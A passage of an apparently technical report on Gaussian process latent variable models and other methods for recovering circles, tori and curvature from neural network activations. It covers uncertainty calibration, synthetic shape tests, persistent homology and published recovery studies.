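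Bayesian PCA puts a prior on W and infers a distribution over it. If we treat the latent positions as known and also estimate the centre of the data, each coordinate of the mapping at position x has a variance of about σ²(1 + |x|²)/N. The variance grows with distance from the centre because an error in the slope shifts the mapping more at positions further out. On the noisy circle all positions are equally far from the centre, so the standard deviation is the same everywhere, at 0.012 for 200 activations.

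| Method | Position uncertainty | Mapping uncertainty | Observation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | none | none | none |
| PPCA | same for every activation | none | one variance |
| Bootstrapped PCA | none | variation of the fitted subspace | none |
| Bayesian PCA | nearly the same for every activation | grows with distance from the centre | one variance |
| Original GPLVM | none | depends on nearby activations, with positions treated as exact | one variance |
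| Bayesian GPLVM | separate for each activation | depends on nearby activations and on their position uncertainty | one variance |

The Bayesian GPLVM is the only method in the table with a separate position uncertainty for each activation and a mapping uncertainty that depends on where the data lie. But the usual version assumes that errors in the positions and in the mapping are independent, so it tends to underestimate both uncertainties.

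### Position uncertainty on the complete circle

The position uncertainty of 0.1 radians on a known noisy circle is the noise σ divided by the radius r. No method can estimate the angle of a single activation much more precisely than that without prior knowledge of the angle.

PPCA has no angle parameter, but an analyst who recognises the circle can calculate an angle from the fitted plane. The posterior for a typical activation is centred at radius 0.98 and has a standard deviation of 0.099 along the tangent, both measured in activation space, so the angle has a standard deviation of 0.099/0.98 = 0.101 radians. Using a plane estimated from 200 activations instead of the true one makes almost no difference. A GPLVM is practically no more accurate than PPCA for placing activations on a complete, evenly covered circle.

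The error bars still behave differently for individual activations. If the curve is known and has one latent coordinate, the variance of the position is approximately

S ≈ σ² / (|f′(x)|² − (y − f(x))·f″(x)),

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the mapping. The term |f′(x)|² is the squared speed of the curve, so position errors are smaller where the curve is stretched out. PPCA has this term too, but its speed is constant.

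The other term in the denominator comes from curvature and vanishes for a linear mapping, whose second derivative is zero. On the circle, the formula reduces to S ≈ σ²/ρ, where ρ is the activation's distance from the centre within the plane. Noise that pushes an activation inwards to ρ = 0.8 raises the standard deviation of its angle to 0.112 radians, and noise that pushes it outwards to ρ = 1.2 lowers it to 0.091. An activation at the exact centre would be equally close to every point on the circle, so it would contain no information about the angle. PPCA would give it the same error bar as any other activation, and it also assigns its highest density to this empty region.

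In a fitted GPLVM, the mapping from latent positions to activations is also uncertain, with variance v(x) at position x. Each coordinate of an activation therefore varies around the fitted curve with variance σ² + v(x), rather than the noise variance σ² alone. Since v(x) is larger where activations are sparse, uncertainty about an activation's latent position tends to be larger there too.

### Removing a quarter of the circle

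Suppose we remove the 50 activations in one quarter of the circle and keep the other 150. We assume the angles are known and evenly spaced, to isolate the mapping uncertainty. The GP uses the circular kernel with a lengthscale of 1 and a signal variance that gives its first harmonic a typical radius of 1. The table compares the GP's uncertainty with that of the linear methods.

| Standard deviation | Before removal | After removal, opposite the gap | After removal, middle of the gap |
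|---|---|---|---|
| PPCA, position within the plane | 0.099 | 0.098–0.099 | 0.098–0.099 |
| Bayesian PCA, mapping | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| GP, mapping | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.083 |

All values are in activation space, and the mapping values are for one coordinate. The removal more than quadrupled the GP's mapping uncertainty in the middle of the gap and left it unchanged opposite the gap.

PPCA gives practically the same position error bar as before, both inside and outside the gap. The missing quarter moves PPCA's centre 0.30 away from the gap but has no other obvious effect. The error bar is still valid, because an activation from the gap would still lie in the fitted plane and PPCA would still locate it there to within about 0.1. But PPCA has no curve, so its error bar cannot include uncertainty about where the curve runs. Bayesian PCA's uncertainty increases somewhat in the gap because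 the gap is now further from the centre of the data.

The GP also fits a curve across the missing quarter of the circle, but that curve is biased inward. Averaged over the noise, it crosses the middle of the gap at a radius of 0.85 instead of 1. A straight line between the ends of the gap would cross at 0.71, so the fitted curve is about halfway between that line and the true circle. Its error of 0.15 is just under two posterior standard deviations. An analyst who plotted only the fitted curve would see a slightly flattened circle and have no reason to doubt the flattened part.

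How much the uncertainty grows in the gap depends on the kernel. Doubling the lengthscale to 2, with the signal variance adjusted to match, lowers the uncertainty in the middle of the gap from 0.083 to 0.046. As the lengthscale increases further, only ellipses remain plausible, and the uncertainty approaches the 0.021 of Bayesian PCA. A fit to the noisy circle should favour a long lengthscale, but the fit estimates it from activations outside the gap. If the real curve had a sharp bend only inside the gap, the GP's uncertainty there would be too small.

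Mapping uncertainty also makes the position of a new activation less certain. In the middle of the gap, the combined standard deviation of noise and mapping is √(0.1² + 0.083²) = 0.13 per coordinate, so a new activation from there gets a wider error bar on its position than one from the well-covered part of the circle.

### A shared kernel spreads uncertainty equally

The standard GPLVM uses one kernel for all D coordinates, so each coordinate of the mapping has the same variance v(x). *Statistics Under Stochastic Metrics* (Pedersen, 2023) describes this as a common assumption that keeps the model simple.

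In the gap in the circle, the GP is as uncertain about each of the 62 directions outside the circle's plane as about the two inside it, even though the true curve never leaves that plane. The typical size of the mapping error is 0.083 × √2 = 0.12 within the plane and 0.67 over all 64 coordinates. Nearly all of the larger figure comes from directions in which the curve does not move.

Sharing can also make the uncertainty too small. Suppose that a curve makes one large, slow turn in most of its directions and a small, quick ripple in a few others. The large turn dominates the likelihood and pushes the fit towards a long lengthscale. The model then gives low probability to quick changes between neighbouring activations, so its uncertainty about the ripple may be too small wherever activations are sparse.

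A GPLVM can use separate kernels for different coordinates. Lawrence compares the choice between shared and separate kernels to the choice between PPCA, which has one noise variance, and factor analysis, which has a separate variance for each coordinate. But the natural axes of activation space may not match the directions in which the manifold bends.

### Unequal noise and false confidence

Equal noise in every direction is a more serious assumption because it can make position uncertainty far too small. Suppose the noise on the circle has a standard deviation of 0.2 along the tangent and 0.05 in each of the other 63 directions. This could happen if the context of a token shifts its activation back and forth along the curve. A model with a single noise variance has to pool all directions, which gives

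(0.2² + 63 × 0.05²)/64 = 0.0031,

or a standard deviation of 0.056. The tangent has almost no influence on this average because it is only one direction out of 64. Yet it is the direction that determines the error in the angle.

The model therefore gives each angle a standard deviation of about 0.056 radians, while the real error has a standard deviation of 0.2. A nominal 95% interval extends 0.109 radians to either side of the estimate and contains the true angle only about 41% of the time. It would have to be 3.6 times as wide to reach 95%. Longer activation vectors make the coverage slightly worse, because the quiet directions get even more weight in the average.

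This calculation assumes that we measure the noise from the true positions. A real fit has to estimate those positions, and it can match an activation displaced along the curve by assigning it a different angle. Noise along the curve then hardly appears in the residuals, so the estimated noise falls to about 0.05 and the interval covers about 38% of the true angles. Collecting more activations does not help, because the estimate is already close to the value it converges to.

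The error bars can also be too wide. If the noise were 0.05 along the tangent and 0.2 elsewhere, the pooled estimate would be 0.198, which would make the error bars about four times too wide. The analyst would then underestimate how precisely the activations encode the angle.

A separate noise variance for each coordinate would not fix the problem in this example, because the tangent's direction changes with the angle and no fixed set of axes isolates it. More fundamentally, tangential noise looks the same as a real difference in position, so an analyst needs outside information about the positions to measure it, such as many activations that share a label. Gupta and colleagues used such labels to measure how far activations for the same weekday scatter. Without labels, only a test with known positions can show whether the intervals have the right coverage.

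### Splitting a prediction's variance into two parts

When a GPLVM predicts an unseen coordinate of an activation, the error bar on the prediction combines all three kinds of uncertainty. Ajirak, Ravishankar and Djurić (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Probabilistic Machine Learning Models*, separate observation noise from the rest. They start from the law of total variance,

Var[y] = E[Var(y | x, f)] + Var(E[y | x, f]).

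In the first term, the position x and the mapping f are fixed, so the only remaining variation is noise. The average of this variation is called aleatoric uncertainty. The second term measures how much the expected value of y changes as x and f vary over their plausible values. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and it combines uncertainty about the position with uncertainty about the mapping.

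Their model gives each output its own GP and its own noise variance. To save computation, it approximates each GP by a weighted sum of sines and cosines with random frequencies. They estimate the two terms by drawing 100 samples of the new activation's position for each of 100 samples of the training positions and averaging the results.

They tested this on 1,000 artificial data points, using 800 for training. Each point had a two-dimensional latent position and four outputs: a linear function, a square, a sine and a step from −1 to 1, all with added noise of variance 1. The model had to predict one output from the other three. They ran the experiment 50 times for each of six numbers of frequencies, from 10 to 500.

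The noise estimate was accurate at every setting for the linear output but much too high for the step function. A smooth GP cannot follow a jump, so the model fits part of the jump as noise. The step function also had the highest epistemic uncertainty, and the sine had the lowest.

The error on the step function matters for activation manifolds because a network may represent some quantities as separate states, or its estimate of a quantity may jump at a certain token. A GPLVM fitted to such activations could treat the jumps as observation noise, and an analyst might then conclude that the network encodes the quantity imprecisely. The noise estimate alone is not enough to tell whether high noise comes from the network or from a kernel that is too smooth.

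The experiment is a weaker test of epistemic uncertainty. Ajirak and colleagues can check their estimate of the first term against the true noise variance, but they have no reference value for the second. They also leave out the extra error from their own sampling. They define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from too little training data, but their second term includes uncertainty about the new activation's position. On the noisy circle, that uncertainty would stay at 0.1 radians however many activations the analyst collected.

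### From uncertain mappings to uncertain distances

Since the latent coordinates are not unique, distances between latent positions mean little on their own. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, gives an example in which each position x in a latent plane rotates around the origin by an angle of sin(π|x|). Positions with a standard Gaussian distribution keep that distribution after the rotation, so both arrangements are equally probable under the prior, but the distances between positions change.

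Distances in activation space avoid this ambiguity. With one latent coordinate, the length of a piece of the curve is the integral of its speed |f′(x)|. With several coordinates, the derivatives form a D × q Jacobian matrix J, and the metric G = JᵀJ gives the squared length of a small latent step dx as dxᵀG dx. A geodesic is a shortest path under this metric.

If the mapping is uncertain, so are J and G. The derivative of a GP with a smooth kernel is also a GP, which means that each row of J is Gaussian, with a covariance Σ_J that all rows share. Tosi, Hauberg and colleagues (2014), in *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries*, use this to compute the expected metric,

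E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + DΣ_J.

The first term is the metric of the average mapping. The second is never negative, so uncertainty makes distances longer, and geodesics tend to avoid regions where the mapping is uncertain.

On the noisy circle, the true squared speed is 1. With all 200 activations and the kernel from the gap example, the uncertainty term adds about 0.14, which makes distances along the circle about 7% too long. After we remove a quarter of the activations, the term averages about 0.65 inside the gap, and a path through the gap is more than a quarter longer than the true arc. These distances are useful for choosing a path that stays near the data, but less suitable for measuring how widely a network spaces its values, because the uncertainty term lengthens stretches with few activations.

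Tosi and colleagues compared geodesics with straight lines through the latent space, using images and human movement. They fitted a two-dimensional latent space to 72 photographs of a rubber duck on a turntable, taken 5 degrees apart, and generated 50 images along each type of path between the same two positions. Except near its ends, the straight line produced images far from any real photograph. The images along the geodesic were about as close to real ones as the model's reconstructions of its training data. In recordings of jumping jacks, the person's forearm length changed drastically along the straight line but stayed nearly correct along the geodesic. These are single examples in which the data form a simple loop in the latent space, but forearm length is a good test because its true value is known and the model had no rule that kept it constant.

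Hauberg's experiment closely resembles the noisy circle. He generated 200 points on a circle with an added bend in a third dimension, placed them in 1,000 dimensions, and added noise of 0.1 to every coordinate. He fixed the latent positions as a ring in a plane and fitted the mapping with a GP. When he used only the GP's average mapping, the geodesics left the ring. This average becomes constant far from the data, so crossing an empty region adds almost no length. Hauberg calls such regions teleports. When he included the uncertainty term, the geodesics roughly followed the ring.

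He also compared the length of each geodesic with that of the correct arc between the same points. The correlation was 0.997 with the uncertainty term and 0.843 without it. But he measured both lengths with the fitted model's own metric, so a high correlation does not mean that the distances are right. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, reached 0.975 even though its geodesics were almost straight lines across the ring. A measure of how far each path strayed from the correct arc separated the methods better, with values of 0.86 for the GP, 2.83 for the autoencoder and 5.44 for the average mapping alone.

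Because Hauberg fixed the latent positions, this tested GP regression rather than a complete GPLVM. He also notes that the uncertainty term does not guarantee that shortest paths stay near the data. For a squared-exponential kernel, the entries of Σ_J far from the data approach s²/ℓ², which is small if the lengthscale ℓ is long. On the plain noisy circle with two latent coordinates, the mapping from the latent ring to activation space is linear, so fitting could produce a very long lengthscale. The shortest path between opposite points would then pass through the empty centre.

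### Expected lengths and curvature

A path's length under the expected metric is slightly greater than its expected length, because the metric averages squared speeds and then takes the square root instead of averaging the speeds themselves. In *Identifying latent distances with Finslerian geometry*, Pouplin, Eklund and colleagues (2022) define a metric whose lengths are the expected lengths. It is a Finsler metric, a generalisation of a Riemannian metric that doesn't require an inner product to define lengths. They prove that for GPs the difference between the two metrics shrinks in proportion to 1/D, and conclude that the simpler expected metric is accurate enough in high dimensions.

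When the average mapping is constant and all movement comes from uncertainty, the relative difference is about 1/(4D) for D coordinates, which is 0.4% for 64 coordinates and 0.01% for 2,304. This estimate relies on the model's assumption that the coordinates are independent and equally uncertain. If all the uncertainty lay in six directions, the difference would be about 4%, however many coordinates the activation vector has. The proof only compares two ways of summarising a fitted model, and neither corrects a wrong lengthscale or noise variance.

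Curvature is harder to estimate than distance. A surface's intrinsic curvature depends on how the metric changes from place to place, which Christoffel symbols describe. The exact expectation of these symbols involves the product of a random matrix and the inverse of another, and Pedersen knows of no formula for it. She instead computes the symbols from the expected metric, as if that metric were certain. This is fast and offers a way to compute the surface's curvature, but she says it is unclear how good the approximation is.

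A curve has only extrinsic curvature, which depends on the second derivative of the mapping. Each derivative amplifies the small, quick wiggles that noisy data cannot rule out. On the complete noisy circle with 200 activations and a lengthscale of 1, the posterior uncertainty over all 64 coordinates has a typical length of 0.16 for the curve's location, 0.37 for its first derivative and 1.26 for its second. The true vectors all have length 1. The curve's location is therefore well determined and its direction roughly so, but the uncertainty in the second derivative is larger than the second derivative itself. Doubling the lengthscale reduces that uncertainty to 0.52, so at this sample size the apparent precision of a curvature estimate depends heavily on the kernel.

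## Testing shape recovery on synthetic circles and curves

A GPLVM always returns latent positions and a smooth mapping, even when the activations don't lie near a simple shape. An analyst can test how far to trust its output by fitting the model to artificial activations of known shape and measuring how much of the shape it recovers. A noisy circle is too easy a test, because PCA already locates activations on a complete circle about as accurately as a GPLVM does.

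### Generating the shapes

Each artificial activation starts as a noise-free point f with a few coordinates. The equation

y = Bf + ε

turns it into an activation of length D. The matrix B has perpendicular columns of length 1. To construct it, fill a matrix with standard Gaussian numbers and orthonormalise the columns, which gives the shape a random orientation. The orientation matters for any method whose results depend on the choice of axes.

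| Shape | Noise-free coordinates | Independent loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar circle | cos θ, sin θ | 1 | 0 |
| Harmonic circle | aₘ cos mθ, aₘ sin mθ for m = 1, 2, 3, … | 1 | 0 |
| Open arc | cos θ, sin θ, with θ between 0 and L < 2π | 0 | 0 |
| Flat torus | cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ | 2 | 1 |
| Doughnut torus | (R + r cos φ) cos θ, (R + r cos φ) sin θ, r sin φ | 2 | 1 |
| Sphere | three standard Gaussian numbers, divided by the length of the vector they form | 0 | 1 |

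The harmonic circle is the closest of these to the character-count curve, because it winds through many dimensions. Its speed is √(Σ m²aₘ²) everywhere. If the squared amplitudes of the first three harmonics are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, every point is at distance 1 from the centre, as on the planar circle, but the curve is 9.7 long instead of 6.3 and occupies six dimensions. With noise of 0.1, the angle estimated from the first two principal components has an error of about 0.12 radians. A method that used the whole curve could reach about 0.065, so a GPLVM could do better than PCA on this shape. If all the harmonics share a common factor, as 2 and 4 do, the curve retraces itself and no longer determines θ.

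The two tori have the same topology but different geometry. The flat torus has no intrinsic curvature, while the doughnut has positive curvature on its outer side and negative curvature on its inner side. Sampling the angles uniformly at random also covers the doughnut unevenly. With R = 2 and r = 1, the innermost part gets three times as many points per unit of area as the outermost part.

A flat latent plane cannot cover a torus without a cut. In *Atlas Gaussian processes on restricted domains and point clouds*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided a torus of 625 points into eight overlapping pieces and fitted a GPLVM with two latent coordinates to each. To move between pieces, their method maps a latent position to the data space, then searches for the matching position in the neighbouring latent space. The alternative is to use a toroidal latent space, as in the mGPLVM, which identified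 the correct closed shape in all 30 of its simulated comparisons.

A three-quarter arc produces the same data as a full circle with a quarter of its activations missing, so no method can distinguish them. A test of whether a method can identify an open curve should therefore use a shape whose ends point away from each other, such as a helix.

### Matching real activations

The synthetic data in a convincing test should have roughly the same variance spectrum as real activations. On the harmonic circle, each harmonic contributes two equal eigenvalues of aₘ²/2. An analyst can therefore compute the eigenvalues of real centroids, sum them in consecutive pairs, and use the sums as the squared amplitudes. The match is only approximate because real eigenvalues rarely come in equal pairs.

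The spectrum doesn't determine which harmonic gets which amplitude. Reversing the order in the example, with 0.1 for the first harmonic and 0.7 for the third, leaves every eigenvalue unchanged but makes the curve 16.9 long. It also brings distant parts of the curve closer together, reducing the distance between points a third of a turn apart from 1.64 to 0.95. The first two principal components now go round three times for each turn of θ. A test should include both orders, since a method may succeed on one and fail on the other.

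The synthetic noise should also resemble real noise. One way is to add the differences between individual activations and their centroids, in random order, to the synthetic curve. If the real scatter is strongest along the real curve, a randomly rotated synthetic curve will lose that alignment. The analyst can restore it by adding extra noise along the synthetic curve's tangent. This matters because tangential noise made the error bars in the earlier example far too narrow.

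With the same noise per coordinate, total noise grows with the dimension of the activations. At 0.1 per coordinate, it has a typical length of 0.8 in 64 dimensions and 4.8 in 2,304, although the noise along the curve is the same. Higher-dimensional activations also need larger samples. When the number of activations N and the dimension D are both large, PCA can detect a direction only if the curve's variance along it exceeds about σ²√(D/N), where σ is the noise per coordinate. For D = 2,304 and σ = 0.1, that limit is 0.034 with 200 activations and 0.068 with 50. Each direction of the third harmonic has a variance of 0.05, so PCA could detect it with 200 activations but not with 50.

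The full test then runs as follows.

1. Choose a shape, a sample size and a noise level. A basic grid has 100, 300 and 1,000 activations, noise of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and two lengths, 64 and the length of the real activations.
2. Repeat the test with uneven sampling and with a gap. Drawing θ with a density proportional to exp(cos θ) makes the densest part of a circle 7.4 times as dense as the sparsest. For the gap, remove all activations from one quarter of the circle.
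3. Generate at least 20 datasets per setting and record the random seeds.
4. Fit each dataset from several starting positions, including PCA scores, and keep the fit with the highest objective. Do not pick the fit with the best recovery score, because real activations have no such score.
5. Run PCA on the same data as a baseline. As a best case for the mapping, also fit a GP that receives the true positions.
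6. Compute every score for every dataset and report the whole spread, including complete failures.

### Angles and distances

Angular error compares estimated angles θ̂ₙ with true angles θₙ after aligning them by a shift and possibly a reflection. The best shift is the direction of the sum of unit vectors drawn at the angles θₙ − θ̂ₙ. The error is the root mean square of the differences that remain after this shift, wrapped to between −π and π. To allow for reflection, the calculation is repeated with the sign of every θ̂ₙ reversed, and the smaller result is kept. Random guesses give an error of about 1.8 radians, and the lowest achievable error on the planar circle with noise of 0.1 is about 0.1 radians.

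Other shapes need other alignments. On a sphere, the analyst finds the rotation or reflection that best matches the estimated points to the true ones. On a torus, the fit may also swap the two angles, or return θ + φ and φ instead of θ and φ. For an open curve, the absolute value of the rank correlation between true and estimated positions is enough.

A second score is the correlation between true and estimated distances along the manifold over all pairs of activations. This correlation can be high even when the estimated distances are wrong. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) compares distances along a manifold with straight-line distances in recordings of neurons, and finds that the two agree for nearest neighbours but diverge for points further apart. On a unit circle, two points separated by an angle Δ are a distance Δ apart along the curve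 and 2 sin(Δ/2) apart in a straight line. The correlation between these distances is 0.98 and their rank correlation is exactly 1, even though the straight line between opposite points is 36% too short. The autoencoder in Hauberg's experiment scored almost as well with similar shortcuts. The correlation should therefore be reported with the average ratio of estimated to true distance.

### Persistent homology

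Persistent homology finds loops and cavities in a set of points without needing a latent space. Pedersen describes a common version.

1. Choose a distance ε and connect every pair of points that are no further apart than ε.
2. Fill in every triangle whose three corners are all connected, and every solid pyramid whose four corners are all connected.
3. Count the separate pieces, the loops that the filled triangles leave open, and the enclosed cavities. These counts are called Betti numbers.
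4. Increase ε and repeat, noting the value at which each loop or cavity appears and the value at which it disappears.
5. Draw a bar between the two values for each one. Long bars suggest real features of the shape, and short bars suggest noise.

For 200 random noise-free points on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears when ε reaches the largest gap between neighbours, typically about 0.18, and disappears at about √3 = 1.73, when a triangle can span the centre. In high dimensions, noise shortens this long bar. With noise of 0.1 in 64 dimensions, every squared distance grows by about 1.28, and the loop disappears at only about twice the ε at which it appears. In 2,304 dimensions, the same noise makes typical distances range from 6.8 for neighbours to 7.1 for opposite points, and the loop is almost undetectable.

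First projecting the activations onto their leading principal components removes most of this noise. If the model has a circular latent space, testing whether the fitted curve closes can't show whether the activations form a closed loop, because the fitted curve closes by construction.

Gaps also shorten the bar. The loop appears only at a scale of 1.41 if a quarter of the circle is missing, and never appears if a third or more is missing. Persistent homology does not use labels, so it would detect a perfect loop even if a network arranged the days of the week around a circle in a scrambled order.

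### Curvature error

*A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) measures extrinsic curvature by how fast the tangent space (the flat space that touches the manifold at a point) turns, in a way that does not depend on the latent coordinates. For a curve with any latent coordinate, the formula is

κ = √(|f′|²|f″|² − (f′·f″)²) / |f′|³.

The error is then the average difference between estimated and true curvature, as a share of the true value. The planar and harmonic circles both have constant curvature, so they can't be used to test whether a method finds where a curve bends most. Giving the sine and cosine terms different amplitudes makes the curvature vary. For example, an ellipse with half-axes of 1.5 and 0.75 has a curvature of 2.67 at the ends of its long axis and 0.33 at the ends of its short axis.

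The table shows how the scores respond to four deliberate faults in an otherwise perfect, noise-free fit to a circle of radius 1.

| Fault | Angular error | Distance correlation | Loop found in the fit | Estimated curvature (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fit cuts the circle open at one point | 0 | 0.61 | no | 1 |
| The fit treats the circle's plane as the manifold | 0 | 0.98 | no | 0 |
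| The latent angle is stretched to θ + 0.5 sin θ | 0.35 | 1.00 | yes | 1 |
| The curve has an extra ripple of amplitude 0.02, ten times per turn | 0 | 1.00 | yes | 2.15 |

Angular error cannot detect a cut in the circle, because wrapping the angular differences rejoins the two ends. It also penalises harmless stretching of the latent coordinate. The ripple is a fifth as large as the usual noise, but it more than doubles the curvature.

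Posterior samples have a similar problem. A curve drawn from the posterior for the complete noisy circle, with 200 activations and a lengthscale of 1, has a curvature of about 1.4 on average, although the true value is 1. The curvature of the average fitted curve is biased upward much less.

Acosta, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature in Neural Manifolds*, tested a curvature method on smoothly deformed circles, spheres and tori, which are suitable tests because deformation makes their curvature vary from place to place. They report that the method estimated the geometry correctly at realistic noise levels. It also recovered known structure in recordings of hippocampal place cells, neurons that respond to an animal's location. According to the supplement, *Quantifying Extrinsic Curvature* (2023), the method uses a variational autoencoder rather than a GP. The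 results show that curvature estimation can work on such data, but a GPLVM would need its own test.

### How often a known loop survives

The largest test of whether a GPLVM keeps a loop intact used photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, with 72 views of each object, 5 degrees apart. The views should form a loop because they return to the start after a full turn. Pedersen (publishing as Feldager), Hauberg and Hansen reported the test in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Data Visualization* (2021). They also rotated images of handwritten digits and added 5% noise.

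The researchers compared the GPLVM with three other methods, each producing two-dimensional positions. t-SNE and TriMap are popular tools for plotting high-dimensional data, and kernel PCA is a nonlinear version of PCA. For every pair of neighbouring views, they divided the distance between the latent positions by the median distance over all such pairs. If any ratio exceeded 3, they counted the loop as broken. They trained more than 85,000 models over wide ranges of settings.

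| Method | Broken loops, turntable objects | Broken loops, rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 73% | 96.5% |
| TriMap | 77% | 93% |
| Kernel PCA | 42% | 7% |
| GPLVM | 65% | 46% |

The GPLVM broke about two thirds of the object loops even though it started from Isomap, which arranges points by their distances along a neighbour graph. The starting positions still mattered. For one object, Pedersen found no breaks from an Isomap start at any kernel and noise settings tried, while a PCA start led to breaks at almost all of them. Training sometimes broke loops that were intact at the start, and it never repaired broken ones.

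Objects that look similar after half a turn, such as a round bottle and a vase, had more breaks. Their opposite views are nearly identical, so the loop in pixel space passes close to itself, like the harmonic circle with a strong third harmonic.

Intact GPLVM fits generally had a higher likelihood than broken ones, which supports choosing among restarts by likelihood. But Feldager and colleagues describe this only as a tendency, and broken loops were still common when they kept the fit with the highest likelihood. The final kernel variance and noise variance were about the same for intact and broken fits, so neither can be used to detect a break.

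In Lawrence's motion-capture data, by contrast, the torn path had the higher likelihood, probably because three drifting strides do not fit into two latent dimensions as easily as a single turntable loop does. If so, likelihood is a useful guide to topology only when the latent space has enough dimensions for the true shape. The turntable study also found fewer breaks with three or more latent dimensions.

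The percentages depend on the definition of a break. The paper calls the t-SNE rate fairly insensitive to the threshold of 3, but Pedersen's later thesis calls it sensitive. The measure also detects only tears, not folds. If a method flattened a circle onto a line, neighbouring views would stay close and the largest ratio would be about 1.4, so the folded loop would count as intact. Kernel PCA approaches ordinary PCA at some settings, and a linear projection is more likely to fold a loop than to tear it. Kernel PCA's low break rate is therefore weak evidence that it recovers the shape better than a GPLVM.

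### Recovery with the dimension fixed in advance

Stephenson (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps*, tested recovery of a circle and a torus with a different kind of model. In this model, a neural network converts each input into a short list of features, and the inner product of two such lists serves as the kernel for GP regression. The test points z lay near a circle or a torus, with added noise, and the formula

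g(z) = zP + ε[sin(zP_s) cos(zP_c) + sin(zP_s) + 2 cos(zP_c)]

projected and warped them into a higher-dimensional space. Here P, P_s and P_c are random matrices, and the number ε sets the strength of the warp. On a circle, the warp adds both odd and even harmonics, so it is another way to generate a harmonic circle, though without direct control of the amplitudes.

Plots of the learned features resemble the original shapes, but Stephenson gives no recovery score. He also says he "cheated" by setting the number of features in advance to the known dimension. He suggests, but does not carry out, estimating the dimension by training with an arbitrary number of features, computing the metric JᵀJ from the Jacobian J of the feature map, and counting the eigenvalues above the noise variance. Even if this works, a GPLVM has a harder task. Stephenson's model learns its features while predicting a known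 output from known inputs, whereas a GPLVM is given only the outputs, the activations, and has to infer the inputs as well.

### Networks trained on known structure

Synthetic curves with random noise lack much of what a trained network adds to its activations. Training a network on data with known structure gives more realistic activations, but researchers then have to check that the network learned the expected geometry.

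Addition modulo p is a simple example. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p, as a clock does with hours. A network can represent each number a by the angle 2πka/p, for some whole number k, and combine two angles with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The network can then score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest for the correct answer if p is prime and k is not a multiple of p. Using several values of k at once gives a harmonic circle sampled at p angles.

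The order of the numbers around the circle depends on k. With p = 7 and k = 2, the numbers appear in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A perfect circle would then be scored as a failure if angular error were computed from numerical order. An analyst can find k with a Fourier transform of the centroids before scoring the fit.

Hidden Markov models provide a different kind of ground truth. Such a model has an unobserved state that moves at random between K values and influences which token comes next. An observer who knows the model's probabilities can use Bayes' rule after every token to update a belief, which is a list of K probabilities for the current state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) summarises two experiments by Shai and colleagues. In the first, small transformers trained on such sequences encoded the belief linearly in the residual stream. In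 the second, which used several hidden Markov models at once, the belief for each model had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others.

These beliefs give the correct position for every token, not just for centroids. With two states, the belief is one number between 0 and 1 and forms a straight segment in activation space. With three, it lies in a flat triangle. PCA or linear regression can capture both shapes, so a correctly fitted GPLVM should have a long lengthscale and no bends.

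### A ring planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea placed a similar hidden state in natural-looking text. He generated the text with the language model Gemma 2 2B while steering its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the resulting 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. Two control networks were trained, one on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven and one on text generated without steering.

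An ideal observer with access to Gemma's exact token probabilities could identify the active direction for 76.2% of tokens. A linear readout of the trained network reached 57.7%, and random guessing would reach 12.5%. The control network with arbitrary jumps reached about 52%, so most of the trained network's accuracy came from distinguishing the eight directions rather than from using their order.

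The geometry of the eight states is separate from the network's estimate of which one is active. When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, the eight centroids formed a ring in the correct order on the first two principal components. But this ring could be an artefact of averaging, because activations just after a switch may still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Suppose the eight states have completely unrelated vectors of equal length, and each centroid is 80% its own state's vector and 10% each neighbour's. The first two principal components would then show a perfect ring, even though the network had not arranged the states in any order.

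To avoid this, Jerpelea recomputed the centroids using only tokens from before the first switch in each document. The ring disappeared from the first two principal components. Jerpelea then searched for any plane in which the centroids followed the ring order, and found one that explained 38% of their variance. The true order explained more variance than any of the other 2,519 possible orders, but in both control networks it ranked near the middle.

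The ring therefore seems real but weak. Eight centroids with no structure would have, on average, about 29% (2/7) of their variance in such a plane. The 38% result is higher, but it comes from one layer of one trained network. The leakage example would give 41%, more than the result, so excluding tokens after a switch was essential.

This text would be a hard test for a GPLVM. Each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the hidden state (a fair coin flip provides 0.69), and most of the variation in the activations comes from ordinary language. A model with one or two latent coordinates would probably fit that variation instead of the ring. An analyst could vary how long each state lasts or how strongly it affects the text, and measure when the model can recover the ring. But there is little room to steer more strongly, because Jerpelea already chose a strength just low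 enough to preserve the quality of the text.

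## Testing calibration and false discoveries

A GPLVM that recovers a circle can still greatly underestimate the uncertainty in where each activation lies on it. A GPLVM can also return a circle when the activations have no such shape. An analyst can measure how often each error happens by running the whole analysis on artificial datasets, some with a known curve and some with none.

### Counting coverage

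Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. For latent positions on a circle, the test runs as follows.

1. Draw true angles, generate activations from them, and fit the model exactly as on real data.
2. Align the fitted angles with the true ones by a shift and, if necessary, a reflection.
3. Build intervals around each fitted angle at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%. A Gaussian 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side.
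4. Count the share of true angles inside the intervals at each level, measuring differences the shorter way round.
5. Repeat with at least 20 new datasets.

Checking several levels helps identify the fault. If the real errors are twice as large as the stated standard deviations, the three intervals contain 26%, 48% and 67% of the true angles. If the error bars are right for most activations but 10% of them land on a wrong part of the curve, the intervals contain about 45%, 72% and 86%.

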